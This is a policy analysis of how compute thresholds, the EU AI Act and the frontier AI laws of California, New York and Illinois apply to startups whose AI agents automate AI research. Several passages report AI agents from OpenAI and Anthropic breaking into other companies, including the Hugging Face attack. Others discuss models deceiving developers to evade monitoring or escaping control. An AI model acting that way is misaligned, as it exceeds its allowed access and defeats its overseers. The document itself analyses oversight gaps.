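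A compute threshold is also cheap to apply. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a $1 million run reaches only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. A research group with that budget can tell in advance that the rule doesn't apply, without a lawyer or a laboratory to confirm it. No test of dangerous capabilities is as cheap or as predictable. Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds but still expects new capabilities to appear first among the models trained with the most compute.

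Nesov offers a narrower defense of the existing threshold. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the improvements of 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, a developer with the latest methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successor. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only at that level, the threshold is still roughly in the right place. This defense won't hold for long, however, because if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the same capability would take only 10^25 FLOP by early 2028.

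A startup pursuing recursive self-improvement could still cross the compute threshold when it builds a successor to its AI system. The system can discover better training methods in small experiments, but applying them to a successor may take a large training run, and Socher's own definition of the goal includes redoing the pretraining. By then, however, the company's agents may have been working for years without any outside scrutiny. The more efficient their methods are, the smaller the run will be, and the less likely it is to cross the threshold.

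The main weakness of using a compute threshold as a filter is that notification and testing begin only once a model reaches it. Models below the threshold never get the closer look that was supposed to correct for its crudeness. Kaplan's proposal would instead combine tests of a model's final capabilities, of its ability to escape monitoring, and of how much AI contributes to building new systems. These would describe Example Labs much better than the size of its largest training run does, but someone would have to be inside the company to make the measurements.

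Total computation would be easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how a company allocates its computing as one of three things developers should report. A cloud provider already knows how many chip-hours it has billed each customer. Example Labs' bills for 10,000 small experiments would show a total of 180 million chip-hours, even though no single model came near a threshold.

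## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act attaches its duties for advanced AI to individual models, so Example Labs' total cloud spending would not trigger them. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as a kind of product safety law, so it poorly fits a laboratory without a product. Most of it covers AI systems with particular uses, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that chapter through its AI Office.

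### The two tiers

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act sets no minimum amount of computation for such a model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative figure. It is 10^23 FLOP for a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, but Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement, according to its *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

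At H100 rental prices, 10^23 FLOP costs about $190,000. Most startups that pretrain a useful language model will spend more than that, but each of the 10,000 small experiments imagined for Example Labs would use only about a quarter of that computation. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much computation its training used, and a pure coding model could be a borderline case.

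Article 51 creates the upper tier, general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that it does once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

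Designation could cover a model that matches the leading ones with little computation. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarizes the criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. A laboratory without customers has no market reach, but the annex also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which fit a research agent well. The Commission would find it harder to learn that such a model exists than to apply these criteria to it.

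| All general-purpose models | Additional duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
| Inform companies that build the model into their products | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level |
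| Publish a summary of the training content | Track and report serious incidents |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Protect the model and its hardware against attack |

Providers of open models are exempt from some of the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, unless the model has systemic risk. The duties most relevant to concerns about automated research are the additional ones for models with systemic risk, which come largely from Article 55.

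A provider must give notification within two weeks of the day the model meets the threshold or the day the provider knows that it will. A company that has booked the chips for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't wait for the run to finish before notifying. It may argue in its notification that the model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk.

### When the duties begin

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before that date. The duties apply to a model only if its provider places it on the EU market.

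*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary from the safety organization Apollo Research, notes that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle, including development before release. A company that intends to sell such a model in Europe next spring should therefore already be testing it. If the same company had no plans to sell the model, it might have no duties at all, even though developers in that position are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

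### Running a model without releasing it

Under Article 3, placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. On an ordinary reading, a laboratory that only runs its own model has not supplied it to anyone.

Three exclusions support that reading. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until the model reaches the market or the system goes into service. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company specifically develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

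Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. The duties still don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, however, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, don't bind on their own, but that courts use them to interpret the articles.

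Pistillo uses the first of these points to argue that the Act covers internal models. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. A research agent is a model built into a system, since it needs access to code, chips and data to do anything useful. A laboratory that starts using such an agent puts the system into service, and under recital 97 the model inside then counts as placed on the market.

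On this view, the exclusions don't help the laboratory much. Article 2(8) stops applying once the system goes into service. Article 2(6) covers only scientific research, and recital 25 distinguishes this from product-oriented research without defining either.

Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. The AI equivalent of a laboratory experiment might be training a small model to be deceptive in order to study deception. Making better use of graphics chips would count as product-oriented, and so, presumably, would the faster chip programs that Recursive's system wrote. Pistillo concedes that the analogy is unsettled. Scientific research can be large,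 as at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research as scientific.

The claim that an in-house model has been "placed on the market" uses a recital to stretch the wording of an article. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of recital 109 that might exempt more scientific users, because a recital can't override the articles, and the same objection applies here. If running a model inside software were enough to place it on the market, the research exclusion in Article 3(63) would also protect very little, because researchers can hardly study a model without running it.

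Pistillo's distinction between testing a system and using it is a partial answer. An automated laboratory tests thousands of candidate models and uses an agent to design and judge the experiments. The Act could therefore cover the agent without covering the candidates. That would be sensible, because the agent, unlike the candidates, has access to the company's code and computers.

However, the recital's exception for internal processes, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, supports the opposite conclusion. Running experiments on one's own training methods is clearly an internal process, at least until a product depends on the results. The Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, but only if, as in the recital, the process is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights.

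For a model below the systemic-risk tier, the Act is better read as not covering purely in-house research. Above 10^25 FLOP, it is unclear whether the Act covers such research. The Commission could reasonably argue from the words "always be subject" that the exception for internal processes doesn't extend to the most capable models, and it would be strange for a law about systemic risk to exempt them until they were on the market. But "relevant obligations" could also mean only the obligations that apply once a model is on the market. A company would be unwise to rely on either reading before a court has ruled.

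OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 made it a practical question whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident, and argues that companies can't assume models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. Lawyers quoted in the press disagree, saying that the research exemption covers testing. Both could be right if the Act exempts testing but covers routine internal use.

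An agent that breaks into another company and reads customer records probably affects people's rights, so the agent's developer might lose the exception for internal processes. But the developer would lose the exception only after the break-in, when the duty to test the model beforehand is of little use.

### Retraining someone else's model

A startup that builds on an open model may become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects this to happen only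 in exceptional circumstances.

In the earlier example, Example Labs downloads an open model just below the systemic-risk threshold and adds a fifth as much computation in reinforcement learning, which takes the total just above the threshold. A fifth is less than a third, so Example Labs presumably doesn't become a provider. The original developer's model was below the threshold, so nobody has to notify the Commission or test the modified model.

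The Commission could still object, because the one-third rule is only a presumption. Reinforcement learning in about the same proportion made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics, which would be hard to call an insignificant change in capabilities.

If Example Labs spent about $6 million on the reinforcement learning instead of $3.4 million, it would pass 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original model's training compute. It would then be the provider of a new model with a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would probably belong in the upper tier under the wording of Article 51. Because the one-third threshold rises with the original model's compute, Example Labs could add more if it started with a larger model. If the original had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Example Labs could add 10^25 FLOP, for about $19 million, before the presumption applied.

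Developers of open models don't always disclose their training computation. If a company retraining a model doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute fixed thresholds. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. The lower threshold corresponds to only about $63,000 of computing, so a startup that retrains an ordinary model whose training computation is unknown could become a provider very quickly.

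A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary model by modifying it has to document only its own changes, while one that substantially modifies a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. In either case, the duties apply only if the company places the modified model on the EU market, so whether they cover a model retrained for in-house research depends on how the dispute over recital 97 is resolved.

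### A company in San Francisco or London

The AI Act's scope clause, as it stood after the July 2026 amendments, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company in San Francisco with no EU customers, no EU staff and no public release has not placed a model on that market. Even on Pistillo's broad reading, the Act covers a provider's own use of a system only if that use takes place in the EU.

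Very little activity in the EU would change this. Offering a free download that people in the EU can use counts as placing a model on the market, and so does giving access to one paying customer in Munich. Pistillo suggests that it might be enough for staff in an EU office to use an internal agent, or even to use research that an agent produced in California. The argument based on research output is weaker, because the clause on output applies to AI systems, while the testing duties apply to models. Nobody has settled what "in the Union" means for a model that runs on rented chips in Frankfurt under instructions from California.

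No public evidence shows that Recursive or Discovery Loop has entered the EU market. Mirendil's status is less clear. If one of the selected users of Fern is in the EU, and Fern runs on a general-purpose model that Mirendil developed, Mirendil is probably already a provider. The company has not said publicly whether either condition is true.

Recursive's London office doesn't bring it under the Act either, because Britain has left the EU. Britain appears to have no binding rules for frontier models. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it hadn't introduced a bill to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements and can't compel a company to hand one over.

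General British law still applies to the London staff. For example, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime. But the offence requires a person who knows the access is unauthorized, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply it to an agent that broke out on its own.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55 a provider of such a model that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

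Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed too. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026.

Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil did not exist when the first companies signed the code. They could have signed since, because a provider only has to email the Commission a form, but their published statements about safety don't mention the code.

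The safety chapter deals with automated research more directly than the Act does. It lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report that must describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report also outlines how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Signatories promise to go ahead with development or use only if they find the systemic risks acceptable.

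These would be good questions to ask a company like Discovery Loop. The AI Office would learn whether the agents in the company's 5,000 improvement loops run on a model it also plans to sell, and what the company expects those agents to change next. But the report is due when a model goes to market, and Discovery Loop may use its best models in-house for years. A startup could write the same report without signing anything, and would probably learn something by doing so.

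Under the code, small companies may include less detail in their model reports, in proportion to their size, and can ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluation. The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized company requires fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Example Labs has 30 staff and no turnover, so it qualifies despite its $650 million, unless a large company owns enough of it for the two to be counted together.

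Signatories may also face less scrutiny and smaller fines later, as Bertuzzi (2025) expected in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the duties on model providers for the first year, until August 2, 2026. According to Gao's (2026) *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI oversight enters the stage of real enforcement"), the AI Office can now demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, order corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101.

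Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company without revenue can still be fined. The maximum for Example Labs would be €15 million, less than 3% of what it has raised. For many other breaches of the Act, the maximum for small companies is the lower of two such figures, but the 2024 text doesn't apply this rule to providers of general-purpose models.

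In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described a stronger measure, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). This would be a serious threat to OpenAI, but a laboratory that has never put a model on the market would have nothing to withdraw.

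The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins before its powers began. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission did not name the recipients or write to every provider.

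In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The office's requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models. As far as is publicly known, no fine had followed by early December.

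Article 91 lets the Commission request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, and under Article 3 a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the AI Office can question them as providers whatever it decides about unreleased models. Example Labs, which sells no model there, could reply that it isn't a provider. The Commission would then have to establish that internal use counts as placing a model on the market before it could insist on seeing the documents. This is an interpretation of the articles that no startup is known to have tested.

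The AI Office also has limited means of finding a laboratory that doesn't publicize its work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. If a company as small as Example Labs, which has 30 employees, doesn't disclose its accidents, a whistleblower may be the office's best source.

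The main amendment of 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), left most of the rules for general-purpose models unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office some new enforcement powers. Whether the Act covers a model provider still depends on whether the provider places a model on the EU market.

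### Example Labs under the Act

Example Labs currently works only in San Francisco, and its agents run small experiments that each use 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. None of the resulting models reaches even the lower tier, and the company uses all of them internally. The Act doesn't apply to any of this work. If the agents run on a rented Claude model, Anthropic has the duties for that model, but they don't cover what Example Labs' agents discover with it.

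Suppose the company then spends $38 million training its own model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the systemic-risk threshold, and uses it to run the research. If everyone who uses the model is in California, Example Labs still has a strong case that it has placed nothing on the EU market, and it would probably not notify the Commission.

Next, Example Labs hires five researchers in Paris and lets them direct the agents. It is hard to say whether the Act's duties would then apply. The Commission could argue that Example Labs has put a system into service for its own use in the EU, and that models with systemic risk are always subject to the duties. Example Labs would answer that this is internal research and that it has not supplied the model to anyone. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to notify the Commission, though another might suggest moving the researchers outside the EU,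 for example to London.

If Example Labs instead gives a German carmaker access to the model, even as a free trial, the Act clearly applies. The company needs a representative in the EU before the trial starts, and it must have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the training run would pass 10^25 FLOP. It also has to evaluate the model, manage its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. If it signs the code, its model report must describe how it has been using the same model to run its research in San Francisco. The trial would also give the AI Office its first right to request information from the company.

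## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In California, unlike in the EU, a company can have duties for a model it never puts on the market. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies once a company begins a large enough training run. Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil all have offices in California, so SB 53 is probably the AI safety law most likely to cover them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

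### California's two thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers foundation models, which are general models that are trained on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model, and the company that trains it is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

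Most of the duties require both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out.

| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Add summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Write, publish and follow a safety policy |
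| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the safety policy |
| Let staff who handle safety risks report serious dangers, and tell them about this right | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |

The basic transparency report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to mention dangerous capabilities or say whether it tested for any.

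A startup that has raised $1.2 billion but has no product stays below the second threshold, which is based on revenue. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But a company that passes the first threshold has used about $190 million of computing on one model, at H100 rental prices, and can afford to write a safety policy. For now, the revenue test mostly spares companies with plenty of capital. It will make more sense once computing is cheap enough for a small company to reach 10^26 FLOP.

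The test also applies with a delay. A company that releases its first product in January 2027 and takes in $2 billion by the summer doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

The California Legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. According to a legislative analysis, late amendments raised the revenue threshold and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

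### Incidents, penalties and whistleblowers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

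A frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which is the most relevant to automated research, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers might therefore not trigger a report if it hurt nobody and didn't deceive its developer.

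SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The Attorney General might instead sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices, if a court accepted that the legislature hadn't meant to exempt smaller developers from penalties.

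Employees have a stronger remedy. A covered employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a serious danger can sue, seek an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections apply to employees of frontier developers of any size.

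However, a covered employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A 30-person laboratory without a safety team might employ nobody who clearly fits, though a court might include the engineer on call for problems with the agents. Other staff would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but is less useful to someone reporting a danger that breaks no law.

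The whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of the act in that they cover dangers from foundation models of any size. Once a single large training run has made a company a frontier developer, its covered employees can also report dangers from its smaller models.

### Computation by another company

The count of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

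It is less clear what happens when a startup continues training someone else's model. Suppose another company trained an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Example Labs adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning for about $38 million. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the result looks like a frontier model. But the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Example Labs has used less than a fifth of the total.

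On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because the first stopped below the threshold and the second didn't do enough of the computing. A prosecutor could answer that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to that of a frontier model, which includes the original run, so whoever finishes the model is treated as having done all the computing. This would give almost no effect to the words about what the person has used, and courts usually avoid such readings. Still, the argument is good enough that a startup in this position should get legal advice.

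If the open model had already passed 10^26 FLOP, its original developer would be a frontier developer and would keep its duties. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, seems to have assumed the same in her memo approving that state's law. Under the memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company has modified may describe the limits of its knowledge. A developer that publishes its model's parameters may never learn what a startup's agents did with a modified copy on rented chips.

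Research agents discard most of their ideas, and SB 53 doesn't mention abandoned experiments. Their compute probably doesn't count toward the threshold, since the law counts changes that the developer "applies" to a model. The 10,000 experiments imagined for Example Labs use 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total. That doesn't matter if each trains a separate model, but the count would pass the threshold if they all changed the same model and the company kept every change. At the success rate of Karpathy's agent, 20 in 700, Example Labs would keep about 290 changes, which would account for only 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

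### Investors as affiliates

Alphabet's revenue is far above $500 million, and its venture capital arm, GV, co-led the investment in Recursive. Whether Recursive counts as large depends on whether Alphabet is its affiliate. SB 53 defines a company's affiliate as a person who, directly or through intermediaries, controls the company, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it.

The statute doesn't define control, but the word usually means a majority of the votes or some other power to direct the company's management. Recursive's investors put in $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, they together bought about 14% of the company. Mirendil's latest investors, who include Google, would have bought about 20% for $1 billion at the reported valuation of $5 billion.

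An investor with only part of such a stake is unlikely to control Recursive or Mirendil, so Alphabet's revenue probably doesn't count toward theirs. This is an inference from the published figures, and the private shareholder agreements could give one investor unusual powers over the board. Google also rents chips to Mirendil, which gives it some influence, but a supplier doesn't normally control its customers.

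If Alphabet bought a majority of one of these startups, Alphabet's revenue would immediately count toward the startup's. The startup would still have to pass 10^26 FLOP itself to become a large frontier developer, because the statute includes affiliates' revenue but not their computing.

### Models in training and models never released

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, even if it never finishes or releases the model. A chip reservation or a budget presented to investors could be evidence of that intention. If the company plans a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later decides to extend it past 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer at that point.

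SB 53 therefore covers unreleased models, but a small developer has few duties for them. The transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to a third party, and giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Until then, the developer must still report incidents, avoid false statements and protect whistleblowers. The state's incident form must include a question about whether internal use was involved.

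Large frontier developers have to do much more. Their safety policies must explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk that it will get around oversight. These are the most important requirements for a laboratory whose agents do its research. But a laboratory that uses its model only for research has no sales from it, so the requirements don't apply unless it has revenue from elsewhere.

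Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the authorities when a model passes the compute threshold. A Californian startup could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, release nothing, have no reportable incident, and comply fully without the state ever learning that the model exists.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The original text, on the New York State Senate's website, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, as well as models distilled from them. According to JD Supra, distilled models were covered only if they cost more than $5 million to train, and a large developer was one that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

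A startup without revenue could have met that test. At H100 rental prices, one run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost Example Labs almost twice the amount that made a company a large developer.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in *New York Joins California*. The resulting amendment repealed and replaced the original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the main change as replacing the compute-based test for a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. The definitions in the amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) otherwise match California's almost word for word.

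RAISE no longer covers distilled models as a separate category. A distilled model counts only if its own training passes 10^26 FLOP, and using that much compute would defeat much of the purpose of distillation. Even the original clause would have left out some startups. A company that spent $6 million distilling one model would have been far below the $100 million needed to qualify as a large developer.

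New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. In New York, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A large developer's safety policy must describe "in detail" how it handles risks, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. California also lets a large developer set its own reasonable schedule for sending summaries about internal use, while in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

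The new office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help pay its costs, while academic research is exempt (BillTrack50, 2026). RAISE has no whistleblower chapter like California's.

New York's RAISE Act defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If a startup and another company planned together for one to pretrain a model and the other to finish it, New York might be able to add their computing together. A startup that downloaded an open model would be much less exposed to this, because it would have no agreement with the original developer.

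RAISE applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The law probably wouldn't cover a laboratory with all its staff and chips in California and no outside users, but renting a data center in New York could bring that laboratory under it.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in early July 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act closely follows California's approach and also defines affiliates by control, so a minority investor's revenue probably wouldn't count in Illinois either.

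| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the safety policy and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
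| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duties that begin in January 2027 include whistleblower protections. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the act as applying to large frontier developers, who must also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

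The audit checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety policies. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. A company that becomes large after October 2027 gets 90 days before the requirement begins. That is a short time for a startup that has never had a safety policy, although it will have had some warning from its revenue.

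Under California's system, large developers write their own policies and summarize their own assessments. An outside auditor could correct this weakness, but the auditor checks the company against its own policy, so a vague policy would make the audit easy to pass.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers operate their most advanced models in all three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common rules wherever they are based. Both arguments are strong for a company with customers nationwide but much weaker for a laboratory that runs its model in one state and sells nothing, since it has no reason to meet the other two states' standards.

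### Independent assessment in California

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills on outside auditors, which SB 53 had not required. One of them, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), creates a category of state-approved assessors called independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish approval criteria by January 1, 2028. The organizations will need technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

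AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not conduct the audits the bill covers. Registered auditors may not take a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Nvidia would be a doubtful auditor of Recursive under that standard because it is an investor in the company.

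Neither law fills the gap for startups. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an assessor, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. The bill could have been much stronger without the August amendments, which removed a planned state commission on AI standards and the power to develop minimum safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those amendments but still considered it too early for California to create its own system for approving assessors.

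A startup might choose an assessment anyway, because a court can consider it as evidence if somebody later sues over harm from the startup's AI system. The assessment wouldn't settle the case, but it could help the startup show that it had taken reasonable care. Nobody outside Example Labs uses its systems, so such a lawsuit is fairly unlikely until something goes badly wrong.

In the longer term, California's framework for AI audits may make a future requirement practical. If the state later decides that startups need outside checks, it will have rules for choosing who does them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia as states that now have such a framework. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". But California's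 registry of auditors may not open for another two years, which is slow for such a fast-moving field.

### Enforcement and the yearly review

Of the three laws, only California's is already in force, so any enforcement so far would have been under that law. The Attorney General must sue to obtain a civil penalty, and such a lawsuit would normally be public, but incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from public records requests. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an aggregated, anonymized report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

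These reports will contain little information about small laboratories that have not passed 10^26 FLOP, because those laboratories don't have to report anything. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. Members of the public can also submit reports, but only if they learn of an incident.

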